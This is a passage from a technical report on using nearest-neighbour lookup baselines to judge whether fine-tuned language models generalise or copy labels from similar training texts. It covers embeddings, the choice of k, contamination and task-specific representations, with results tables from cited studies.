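# Nearest-neighbour baselines as a test of what fine-tuned language models learn

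## What fine-tuning on labels can teach, and what a lookup measures

A nearest-neighbour baseline, also called a lookup baseline or lookup, labels a new text by finding the most similar text in a training set and returning that text's label. Researchers compare it with a language model fine-tuned on the same training set to help find out what the model learned. The model may have learned how the task works, or it may give each new text the label of the most similar training texts, which is all the baseline can do.

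Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of one task. It follows pretraining, a much longer round of training in which the model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Each fine-tuning example pairs an input with the right answer, called its label. For a shop that wants to sort customer messages into "delivery", "billing" and "returns", the inputs are past messages and the labels are the categories that staff gave them. Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, describes the method that spread with BERT, one of the first widely used language models of the current design. The engineer replaces the layer that predicts words with a new layer that has one output per category, then trains the whole model to give the correct label a high probability.

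The shop fine-tunes the model on some of its labelled messages, the training set, and keeps others back as a test set. The model's test accuracy is the share of test messages it labels correctly. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* also recommends keeping back a test set. It warns of overfitting, where a model improves at first and then memorises the dataset instead of learning anything that carries over to new examples.

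OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, but fine-tuning still makes economic sense for sorting text into fixed categories. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much larger models that worked from written instructions. The small models were competitive and often better on four standard datasets, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer large models may well have closed any gap in accuracy, but a cost gap of that size is harder to close.

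### How a lookup arrives at a label

A lookup needs a way to measure resemblance. The usual one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists, and a language model produces it. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, most researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

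The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the new message "The parcel never came" has the embedding (4, 3), and the training set holds three messages:

| Training message | Label | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the new message |
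|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | delivery | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| "My order has not arrived" | delivery | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "You took the payment twice" | billing | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The first figure is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65. A lookup that consults only the closest message returns "delivery". With k = 3, where k is the number of training neighbours consulted, the lookup takes a majority vote, which "delivery" wins by two to one. Where the labels are numbers, such as star ratings, the lookup returns the mean of the neighbours' labels. These are the standard definitions, as given in *Nearest Neighbors*, a manual page for the popular software library scikit-learn.

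Suppose a customer writes "You charged me for delivery twice". This is a billing matter, but the closest training message might be "You delivered my order twice", labelled "delivery". The lookup would then return the wrong label, because it does not account for how the verb changes the subject of the complaint.

### Three things that go by the name of memorisation

Dankers counts at least four uses of "memorisation" in this field, and people who argue about whether a model "just memorised" its training data often mean different things by the word. Distinguishing three of these uses helps avoid that confusion.

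Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, describe reproducing training text word for word as a prominent definition of memorization in work on large language models. Dankers recounts an early search that found 604 exact matches with the training data among 200,000 texts generated by GPT-2, some of them containing names and phone numbers. This kind of memorization raises privacy and copyright concerns, but a classifier that can only output "delivery", "billing" or "returns" cannot reproduce the texts it was trained on.

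One kind of memorisation is returning a training item's label only because the item was in the training set. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, produced this effect on purpose. In each of 12 text-classification tasks, they replaced the labels of 15% of the training examples with random wrong ones, then fine-tuned four language models until training accuracy was close to its ceiling. For example, the sentence "I love that you found a new job" might be labelled "negative". Nothing in the sentence's tone suggests that label, so a model that returns it has stored it. The formal definitions of this kind of memorisation are counterfactual, comparing models trained with and without the item.

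Label copying means giving a test item the label of similar training items, whether or not that label is right. The model cannot have stored the label of a test item it has never seen, but it may have stored the labels of similar training items and reused them. A model can also store labels without copying them to new items. For example, it might retain the wrong label for one complaint and still classify similar complaints correctly.

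From here on, this report is about label copying, as opposed to generalisation. Generalisation here means answering new items correctly when copying the labels of similar training items would not have given the correct answer. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any success on unseen items. By that definition the lookup generalises too, so comparing a fine-tuned model with it could not distinguish generalisation from label copying.

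### Why a high test score leaves the question open

People often make a test set by splitting one pool of labelled texts, so many test items closely resemble training items. AG News, a collection of news reports sorted into four topics, has a test item about the insurer Allianz fighting a US court ruling on the attacks on the World Trade Center. Its nearest training example is another report on Allianz and the same ruling. A model could label the test report correctly because it has learned what makes a story business news, or because it has stored the label of the other report.

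Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, gave each test example the label of the most similar training example. They measured similarity with a general embedding, meaning one from a model that was not trained on the task's labels. On AG News, this copying was 89.8% accurate, compared with 95.5% for a fine-tuned model and about 26% for random guessing. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, copying was 45.9% accurate, compared with 89.9% for the fine-tuned model and 33% for guessing. So a score in the nineties on AG News is weak evidence that a model has learned what the topics are. A score of 90% on MNLI is much harder to explain by resemblance to training examples, at least the kind a general embedding captures.

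Cleaning the test set is of limited help. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that the most common way to measure overlap between training and test data is to compare strings directly. Comparing strings misses semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test item but solved by the same step or answer. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of programming problems. No single standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs they found.

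The same researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, whose items had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, though these are a poor control because Olmo 3 scored near chance on them to begin with. The model had evidently learned something that applied to MuSR items it hadn't trained on, so held-out accuracy alone would have suggested that the fine-tuning was a success. But there was no sign that the improvement extended beyond MuSR.

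Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, note that either generalization or memorization can often explain the same behaviour. To separate the two, they invented a language. Because they wrote its grammar, they could calculate how surprising each sentence should be to a model that had learned the grammar perfectly and stored no sentences. Every grammatical sentence should carry 20.93 bits of surprise, where fewer bits mean a more expected sentence. A model that assigns training sentences fewer bits than that must have stored something about those particular sentences. In the two larger of their three models, this happened late in training, while the surprise for unseen grammatical sentences rose above 20.93 bits.

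Wang and colleagues calculated how well a model could do from knowledge of the rules alone. Nobody can do that calculation for customer messages, because nobody has the grammar that generates them. A lookup instead measures how well resemblance alone does. Scikit-learn classes nearest-neighbour prediction as "non-generalizing" because it only stores the training examples and builds no general model. When the lookup gets an item right, resemblance was enough to answer it. A fine-tuned model's correct answer on that item is therefore no evidence that it used anything more, though the model may have done so.

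### The two readings

In conversation, people tend to frame the dispute as "it learned the task" against "it retrieves similar cases". Psychologists have studied the same contrast in people for decades, under the more neutral names of rule-based and exemplar-based generalization. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, define a rule-based decision as one that uses the few features needed to tell the categories apart, and an exemplar-based decision as one that uses overall similarity to known examples, across many or all features. They treat the two as ends of a continuum.

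Their experiment distinguishes rule-based learners from exemplar-based ones. Green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep), and then has to name a green circle. Both kinds of learner say "dax", since only the green diamond shares a feature with the circle. If the training examples also include a purple circle (fep), a rule-based learner still says "dax", because it has seen feps of both shapes and can ignore shape. For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle now matches a dax in colour and a fep in shape, so either name is equally likely. The drop in accuracy between the two conditions measures how exemplar-based a learner is. In a simple two-dimensional version, linear models showed no drop, a similarity-based method showed a large one, and small neural networks fell in between.

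*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that a language model with one billion parameters behaved almost exactly like a pure exemplar learner, while larger ones behaved more like rule learners. The examples were in the prompt, though, and fine-tuning may work differently.

Dasgupta and colleagues note that exemplar-based learners do badly on new combinations of familiar features, but that a rule applied everywhere goes wrong on rare cases that are real exceptions. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) goes further and argues that rules are insufficient for mastering natural language and seldom necessary, since people depart from them all the time. A model can therefore have learned a task without having learned a clear-cut rule. In practice, a model that copies labels can serve the shop well as long as new messages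 look like old ones.

### Features and facts

The comparison means different things depending on where the answer comes from. In a feature-driven task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, the label can be worked out from the input alone, using features like its tone, topic or logic. If a model gets such an item right where the lookup fails, it has apparently used something in the text that the neighbour's label did not supply.

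In a knowledge-heavy task, the answer depends on facts that the input does not contain. Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, includes "who heads the executive department of west virginia government". Without an accompanying passage, a reader cannot work out the answer from the question. Its nearest training question, in Kambhatla and colleagues' search, is "who's the head of the executive branch of the government", which is close in wording but may well have a different answer. A model can answer correctly from facts it absorbed in pretraining, in which case beating the lookup does not show what fine-tuning taught. A fine-tuned model can also do worse than the lookup. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that simple nearest-neighbour models outperformed one.

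Many real tasks mix the two. Most messages to the shop can be sorted by their content alone, but whether "Is my X200 still covered?" belongs under "returns" or "billing" may depend on the shop's warranty terms.

### The order of a careful test

The cheap steps come first, and each one narrows down which items deserve the next.

1. Decide whether the task is feature-driven, knowledge-heavy or mixed, before seeing any results.
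2. Build the lookup from exactly the examples used for fine-tuning, with a general embedding. Then build a second one with a task-specific embedding, which comes from inside the fine-tuned model and may count quite different texts as similar.
3. Compare the model's and the lookup's predictions on each test item. Two predictors can both score 90% and fail on different texts.
4. Break the results down by the label of the nearest training example, by how similar that example is, and by clusters of related texts.
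5. Run the untuned model, that is, the same model before fine-tuning, on the same items. Fine-tuning gets no credit for what the model could already do.
6. Remove or relabel the training neighbours of selected items, fine-tune again, and see whether the predictions follow. This costs the most, and it is the only step that tests directly whether the neighbours caused the answer.

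## Building the lookup baseline

A lookup is a fair comparison only if it does about as well as any method based on resemblance could. Suppose the shop's fine-tuned model labels 85% of test messages correctly and its lookup labels 60%. If a better embedding would have raised the lookup to 84%, then 24 of the 25 points between them are due to the poor embedding and aren't evidence that the model learned more than resemblance. Whoever runs the comparison should therefore work as hard on the lookup as on the fine-tuning.

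### The plainest version, and what it scored in 2023

The AG News and MNLI figures given earlier come from a comparison by Kambhatla and colleagues, who ran the simplest lookup, with k = 1 and cosine similarity, on eleven English datasets. Nine were classification tasks. The other two were question answering, where they copied the neighbour's answer and counted it as correct only if it matched exactly. Their main general embedding came from SimCSE, a 2021 method that trains a language model to give a sentence nearly the same embedding despite random noise inside the model, and to give different sentences dissimilar embeddings. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 354 million parameters.

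The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven of the classification datasets, with the full training set.

| Dataset | Task | Random labels | Farthest neighbour | Nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news report | 25.7 | 8.5 | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| TweetEval | tone of a tweet | 45.5 | 20.8 | 81.1 | 94.6 |
| SST-2 | tone of a sentence from a film review | 48.9 | 25.1 | 78.9 | 96.8 |
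| IMDb | tone of a whole film review | 50.2 | 40.1 | 72.8 | 95.2 |
| MNLI | does one statement follow from another? | 33.2 | 26.7 | 45.9 | 89.9 |
| ANLI | the same, with items written to fool models | 33.9 | 33.6 | 35.3 | 57.4 |
| WinoGrande | which of two options fills a gap in a sentence? | 49.6 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 78.4 |

The random and farthest-neighbour columns are controls. For the random column, the researchers drew labels at the frequencies found in the data, which gives the score of a predictor that never reads the text. For the farthest-neighbour column, they kept the same embedding and training set but copied the label of the training example least similar to the test example. If the nearest and farthest neighbours score about the same, similarity in that embedding carries almost no information about the label. WinoGrande and ANLI come close to this, with gaps of under two points.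 On AG News, the farthest neighbour has the right label only 8.5% of the time, far below chance, because the text least similar to a sports report is seldom another sports report.

Neither control accounts for some labels being more common than others. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, the lookup scored 62.7% and random labels scored 56.5%. But about two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have beaten the lookup. A baseline should therefore include a third control that always gives the most common label.

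The lookup came closest to the fine-tuned model on texts that people had written for their own purposes, such as news and tweets. It did worst on items that paid workers had written for the datasets. Kambhatla and colleagues point out that the datasets of natural text are also easier, so their figures cannot show whether the difference comes from how the texts were written or how hard the datasets are.

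These numbers depend on the models and embeddings available at the time. On at least one of the seven datasets, the lookup has since improved far more than the fine-tuned model could have, because of a better embedding.

### What to embed

The embedding should cover the part of the input that varies between items and is relevant to the answer. It should leave out text such as an instruction that opens every prompt or a signature at the foot of every email, because shared text makes all the items look more alike. Otherwise, the lookup should get the same input as the model. If the shop's model reads the customer's order history along with the message, a lookup that embeds only the message is at a disadvantage because it has less information, not because it copies labels. The label must never go into the embedding.

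Finding the nearest neighbour takes more care when inputs have two parts. Each ANLI item pairs a premise, which is a paragraph of background, with a hypothesis, usually a single sentence, and different items can share a premise. Kambhatla and colleagues describe a test item about the Toffee Crisp, a British chocolate bar. Its nearest training example had the same premise, but the test hypothesis was that the bar is not sold in the US, while the neighbour's was that the company will make a bar with no toffee. Across ANLI, the average word overlap between a test item and its nearest neighbour was 95%. The long premise dominated the similarity score, even though the answer depends on the short hypothesis. One remedy is to embed the two parts separately and average the similarities, and another is to compare only the hypotheses.

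### Word overlap or embeddings

The older way to measure resemblance is to compare words. TF-IDF, the usual scheme, represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the rest of the collection. Under this scheme, "my parcel is late" and "the package hasn't come" have no resemblance because they share no words.

This is a serious handicap for a lookup. *Evaluating Language Model Applications for Identifying Solution-Related Content in Issue Report Discussions* (2025) tested several classifiers on discussions of software faults and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of relevant items found. Replacing TF-IDF with embeddings from language models raised the lookup's F1 by 128% to 556%, the largest gains of any classifier in the study. The paper attributes the lookup's poor results with TF-IDF to the distances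 between TF-IDF vectors, which mean little because the vectors are very long and mostly zeros.

A word-overlap lookup is still worth running as a second baseline, since it takes minutes. If it gets an item right, shared vocabulary was enough for that item. If only the embedding lookup gets the item right, answering it required at least some recognition of paraphrase.

### Which general embedding

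The choice of embedding can matter more than all the other choices combined. Kambhatla and colleagues also tried an embedding from a pretrained language model without the SimCSE training. The lookup's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.1% on SST-2 and from 72.8% to 64.1% on IMDb, but rose from 35.3% to 39.0% on ANLI.

The spread is wider among current embeddings. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on 26 embedding models and compared it with ten large language models working from written instructions. Four of their eight classification tasks show the range (accuracy in per cent):

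| Task | Lookup, weakest embedding | Lookup, strongest embedding | Best instructed language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 73.4 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' questions, 77 categories) | 70.6 | 91.6 | 85.0 |
| ToxicConversations (abusive comments) | 57.1 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| TweetSentiment (tone of tweets) | 44.9 | 78.9 | 64.2 |

On IMDb, a lookup with a good 2026 embedding scores higher than fine-tuned RoBERTa-large did in 2023, though the newer test used a sample of only 500 reviews. The 22-point gap in 2023 reflected the weakness of SimCSE's embeddings more than what RoBERTa-large had learned.

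The newer figures update only the lookup's side of the comparison, because the language models in that study were not fine-tuned on the tasks. They had the category names and a task description, while the lookup had the full labelled training set. So a lookup's win on Banking77 does not mean it would beat a current model fine-tuned on the same questions.

El Assadi and colleagues warn that the leading embedding models were trained on data that overlaps with these subjects and label sets. If an embedding model has learned from labelled reviews to put favourable ones together, its embedding is no longer general in the sense used here. In that case, the lookup relies on a classifier that somebody else trained, and its 97.8% does not measure plain resemblance. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from this training and how much from better embeddings.

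A sensible response is to run at least two embeddings, one whose published training data leaves out the task and the strongest one available. If a fine-tuned model clearly beats both, it has done something that similarity, as measured by either embedding, does not explain. If it beats the first but only equals the second, the comparison is inconclusive until someone finds out what the stronger embedding was trained on. This problem affects the shop less than users of public benchmarks, because no embedding model has been trained on its private messages, though some may have been trained on similar ones.

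Model size is a poor guide to which embedding will work best. EmbeddingGemma, with 308 million parameters, had the best score on Banking77. F2LLM-14B, with 14 billion, scored 84.7% there and only 58.7% on ToxicConversations, although it was among the best at grouping unlabelled documents. Trying several models is cheap, since El Assadi and colleagues put the computing cost for all 37 of their tasks at between 0.1 and 22 cents per embedding model.

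### The distance

For many embeddings, the alternatives to cosine similarity give the same neighbours. If every embedding has length 1, the ordinary straight-line distance depends only on the cosine:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

When all the vectors have the same length, the text with the highest cosine similarity is also the closest by distance. When their lengths differ, cosine and distance can rank texts differently. Kambhatla and colleagues list using only cosine as a limitation of their study.

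Rows of a table need a different distance, because they mix numbers with categories. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, used a distance whose square is

$$d(a,b)^2=D(a,b)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{a_j-b_j}{s_j}\right)^2$$

Here $D(a,b)$ is the number of categorical columns in which rows $a$ and $b$ differ. The sum runs over the $m$ numerical columns and divides each difference by $s_j$, the column's standard deviation. Without that division, an order's price in pence would far outweigh the number of items in it. The researchers computed the standard deviations from the training rows alone to keep information about the test rows out of the lookup.

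### How many neighbours, and how much each one counts

With more than one neighbour, the lookup needs a rule for combining their labels. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ training items nearest to the test item $x$, and let neighbour $i$ have label $y_i$ and weight $w_i$. For categories, the lookup returns the category $c$ with the largest total weight, where $\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$ is 1 if neighbour $i$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise:

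$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} w_i\,\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$$

For numbers, it returns the weighted mean:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} w_i}$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the majority vote and the plain mean. The common alternative is to set $w_i$ to the neighbour's similarity. Suppose one of the three nearest messages is labelled "billing" and has similarity 0.9, and the other two are labelled "delivery" and have similarity 0.4 each. An equal vote returns "delivery" by two to one, but a similarity-weighted vote returns "billing" by 0.9 to 0.8.

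Real neighbours rarely differ that much. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tried both kinds of vote on six text datasets and found nearly identical results, probably because the nearest few texts in a large training set are all about equally near. Wang, Nie and colleagues weighted each neighbour by one over its distance, which favours the closest ones more strongly. That rule needs a special case for exact duplicates, because their distance is zero and their weight would be infinite.

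The number of neighbours, k, can matter a great deal. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, built a lookup over 1,000 training molecules as a reference point for language models that predict molecular properties. The lookup describes each molecule by 2,048 yes-or-no entries for small structural fragments. The similarity of two molecules is the number of entries that are "yes" for both, divided by the number that are "yes" for at least one. The prediction is the similarity-weighted mean of the property values of the k most similar molecules. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values on 150 test molecules, multiplied by 100, so that 100 is a perfect linear relation.

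| Property | k=1 | k=3 | k=5 | k=10 | k=20 | k=40 | k=60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 76 | 80 | 81 | 81 | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for oil over water) | 40 | 47 | 49 | 43 | 42 | 45 | 43 |
| QM7 (energy that holds the atoms together) | 29 | 51 | 53 | 62 | 64 | 67 | 66 |

The lookup's score on solubility peaks at a k of 5 to 10 and then declines as the lookup starts to include molecules that are not much like the one being predicted. Its score on QM7 keeps improving up to k = 40. Stopping at k = 1 would have set the QM7 baseline at 29, less than half of what similarity alone can achieve, and a language model that scored 50 would have looked impressive.

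The smaller changes in the table are unreliable. For the language models tested on the same 150 molecules, the typical 95% confidence interval was 13 points wide for solubility and 27 to 30 for the other two properties. The ups and downs in the lipophilicity row may be due to chance, but the rise from 29 to 67 is too large for chance to explain.

On text the effect is usually smaller. In Narnoli and Surdeanu's results, going from one neighbour to ten raised the lookup's accuracy from 85% to 88% on AG News, from 68% to 72% on SST-2 and from 69% to 78% on a set of prompts labelled for offensiveness. Using 20 or 30 neighbours added at most one more point on each. Their best figure on SST-2, 73%, is below the 78.9% that Kambhatla and colleagues got from a single neighbour with a different embedding, so a larger k did not make up for the weaker embedding.

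The k = 1 version is worth keeping even where a larger k performs better. Each of its predictions comes from a single training text that a person can read, and the match and mismatch items in a later section are defined by that text's label.

### Tuning on a validation set

The best k isn't known in advance, so it has to be chosen using data other than the test set. The usual method is to hold back part of the training set as a validation set. The builder tries each combination of embedding, k and weighting on the validation set, keeps the best, and only then runs the lookup on the test set. If the fine-tuned model's final training run included the validation items, the lookup should also include them for the test run.

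The same rule also keeps the lookup from being too strong. For tasks that ask whether two texts match, El Assadi and colleagues followed the common practice of picking the similarity threshold that worked best on the test set. They acknowledge that this helps the embeddings and that the language models had no equivalent advantage.

More often, researchers tune the fine-tuned model and neglect the lookup. Where Kambhatla and colleagues found no published settings for their fine-tuned models, they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and lengths of training, but they kept their lookup at k = 1 throughout. That suited their purpose of measuring how far training and test sets overlap, but it puts the lookup at a disadvantage when it is meant to show the most that label copying could achieve.

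The search takes very little computing because, once the embeddings exist, changing k only means counting the votes again. *AutoIntent* (2025), a toolkit for text classification, offers nearest-neighbour methods that run on stored embeddings, alongside fully fine-tuned BERT models. A reasonable range for k is 1 to 51, from which *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tried eight values on pictures. All eight are odd, which rules out tied votes when there are only two categories.

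A well-tuned lookup can still lose to a very simple model. Busch and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. Its only features were counts of each character in the molecule's written formula. On QM7 it reached a correlation of 90, against 67 for the best lookup, and on solubility 89 against 81. The lookup won only on lipophilicity, by 49 to 40. A language model that beats the lookup on QM7 has therefore not necessarily learned any chemistry, since character counts alone are enough to beat it. For text, the equivalent check is a simple classifier trained on word counts, and any table of results should include it beside the lookup.

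### How a baseline goes wrong, and how it shows

Sometimes the neighbours share the topic of the test item but not what decides its label. In one WinoGrande item, Randy uses less hot sauce than Adam, and the task is to decide which of them is more sensitive to spice. Its nearest training example is about whether Randy or Derrick finds it easier to be healthy. The name and subject overlap, but the answer to one has no bearing on the other. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that semantic similarity matters less for this kind of reasoning. Another reason may be that the right answer is one of two options that change with every item, so a label copied from a neighbour is of little use.

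A lookup that uses a general embedding may score near chance, with the nearest and farthest neighbours almost equally distant, while the fine-tuned model does well. This result shows only that the model does not copy labels from texts that are close together in that embedding. It does not prove generalisation, because the model might copy labels from texts that are alike in some other way. The next section therefore repeats the lookup with a task-specific embedding.

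Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose a customer sends the same complaint three times, and a random split puts two copies in the training set and one in the test set. The model and the lookup will both label the third copy correctly, but their agreement is not evidence of how the model treats a new complaint. Near-duplicates show up as a cluster of test items whose nearest neighbour has a similarity close to 1, and as a drop in the lookup's accuracy when those items are left out. Duplicates inside the training set also distort the vote, because with k = 3 all three votes may come from copies of one text. If the validation set contains many near-duplicates, tuning will tend to favour k = 1 for a reason that may not hold on new messages.

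Another way to check for near-copies is to swap the training set. When Kambhatla and colleagues ran the lookup on IMDb reviews with SST-2 sentences as its training examples, it scored 69.9%, only three points below its result with IMDb's own training reviews. Few of its successes on IMDb can therefore have depended on near-copies.

Putting each group of near-duplicates entirely on one side of the split before any training fixes this. If the model has already been trained, the next best option is to report both predictors' results with and without the affected test items. A high similarity score only identifies candidate duplicates, since the closest text by embedding is often not a semantic duplicate.

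Some near-duplicates have different labels. AG News contains two reports that the chip maker Intel had doubled its dividend, one labelled business and the other science and technology. Kambhatla and colleagues read 100 cases in which the neighbour's label was wrong, 20 from each of five datasets, and judged one of the two labels ambiguous or mistaken in most of them. Reading a few dozen such failures is a quick way to tell a bad embedding from bad labels. If the neighbours look unrelated to the test items, the embedding is the problem. If a careful person could have given either label, changing k or the embedding will not help much.

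The last common fault is giving the lookup less data than the model. This tends to happen by accident, such as when someone builds the lookup from a sample to save time. With 500 training examples, the SimCSE lookup scored 79.7% on AG News, ten points less than with the full set. Comparing that score with a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on the full set would show a gap of 16 points, but the gap is 6 when both use the full set. Wang, Nie and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the amount of data in the lookup. Across 19 tabular datasets, always using eight neighbours, average accuracy rose from 72.8% when the lookup had 16 rows to choose from to 85.5% when it had the full training set.

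Comparing the two counts of training examples catches the simple cases, but others are easier to miss. If the engineers added reworded or machine-written examples before fine-tuning, those belong in the lookup too, because the model could have copied their labels. Plotting the lookup's accuracy against the number of training examples also helps. If the curve is still rising steeply at the full size, the lookup's score depends heavily on how many messages the shop labelled, and another few thousand might narrow or close the gap with the model.

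## Lookup inside the fine-tuned model's own representation

The shop's model might label "You charged me for delivery twice" by its similarity to "I'm still paying for the coat I sent back", though the two share few words and a general embedding may place them far apart. If the model does treat them as similar, an embedding from inside the fine-tuned model would show them as neighbours. But fine-tuning arranged that embedding to fit the labels, so a lookup that uses it draws on whatever the model learned. It shows what the model now treats as similar, and can no longer test how well a lookup based on plain resemblance would do.

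### How training brings texts with the same label together

A classifier of the BERT family turns each text into a single list of numbers, $h$, and its last layer turns $h$ into a score for each label. The task-specific embedding is usually $h$. In the simplest design, the score for label $c$ is $w_c\cdot h$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights belonging to that label, and the model converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$. Training reduces the loss $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The change in $h$ that reduces the loss fastest has the direction

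$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=w_y-\sum_c p_c\,w_c$$

For a message labelled "billing", this pushes $h$ towards the "billing" weights and away from the weights of any other label to which the model still assigns substantial probability. A complaint about a double charge and a question about VAT get much the same push. Every message passes through the same network, so training cannot move $h$ for one message alone, and the representations of new billing messages tend to move with those in the training set.

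*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked label clusters in BERT's last layer during fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, where the labels are noun, verb and so on. The centres of three neighbouring clusters moved away from each other as fine-tuning went on.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) studied Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the second half of the fine-tuned networks, the questions clustered by answer letter. When the models were instead given five worked examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, the questions clustered by subject in the early layers. The choice of embedding layer therefore matters, because the late layers of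 a fine-tuned model are the most likely to group items by answer.

### The lookup catches up with the model

Kambhatla and colleagues repeated their one-neighbour lookup with embeddings from the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. On MNLI, the lookup's accuracy rose from 45.9% with the SimCSE embedding to 89.1%, close to the fine-tuned model's own 89.9%. The table gives the lookup's percentage accuracy with RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning.

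| Dataset | Lookup, before fine-tuning | Lookup, after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84.2 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| TweetEval | 72.6 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| SST-2 | 65.1 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| IMDb | 64.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| MNLI | 37.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| ANLI | 39.0 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| WinoGrande | 49.9 | 49.8 | 78.4 |

Except on WinoGrande, the lookup's accuracy is within two points of the model's, whether the model does well or badly. It reaches only 56.3% on ANLI because the model reaches only 57.4%. The lookup's accuracy also stays close to the model's when training data is scarce. With 500 training examples, the model scored 76% on MNLI and the lookup 74%. With the full MNLI training set, the farthest training example had the right label just 2.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the embedding keeps different labels well apart.

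Test items share fewer words with their nearest neighbours in the task-specific embedding than in the general embedding. Across MNLI, the average overlap fell from 34% to 12%. One test item pairs a passage about dances that suggest old courtship rituals with the statement that the dances have equal numbers of men and women. Its nearest neighbour in the general embedding is about dances in Kerala. In the task-specific embedding, its nearest neighbour pairs a passage about hotels with a view of the Himalayas with the statement that all of them have an indoor heated pool. In both the test item and the hotel item, the statement adds a detail that the passage leaves open.

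Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that items close together in this embedding call for the same type of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that they are close because they get the same label. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, since they only count matching labels. One test would be to take items with a single label, such as "contradiction", and check whether neighbours in that set share a type of reasoning more often than random pairs from it do.

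Either way, a close match between the model and this lookup is little evidence for or against copying. If the shop's model had learned a perfect rule for billing complaints, it would place them all together, and the lookup would label every one correctly. A model that relied on similarity to particular past complaints could produce the same arrangement and the same score.

The task-specific lookup does have other uses. It finds the training messages closest to a given test message in the model's representation, which makes them good candidates for the removal and relabelling experiments described later. It can also show how well what the model learned carries over to other kinds of text. For example, fine-tuning on single sentences from SST-2 also helped the lookup classify whole IMDb reviews. With SST-2 sentences as its training examples, it labelled 88.7% of the reviews correctly using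 the fine-tuned embedding, compared with 69.9% using SimCSE.

Similarity scores from the two embeddings are not comparable, though. The average similarity between an MNLI test item and its five nearest training examples was 0.62 in the general embedding and 0.90 in the task-specific one. A threshold of 0.9 might pick out near-duplicates in the general embedding, but in the task-specific one it would also include pairs like the dances and the hotels.

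### Why WinoGrande is different

On WinoGrande, the model scores 78.4%, while the lookup in its own representation scores 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. The farthest neighbour has the right label 47.4% of the time, so distance in this embedding carries almost no information about the answer. The suggestion that semantic similarity matters little for this task cannot explain this failure, because the lookup worked on MNLI even though the task-specific neighbours there were not semantically similar either. It may explain why the general embedding failed. The explanations that follow are inferences that nobody has tested on these embeddings.

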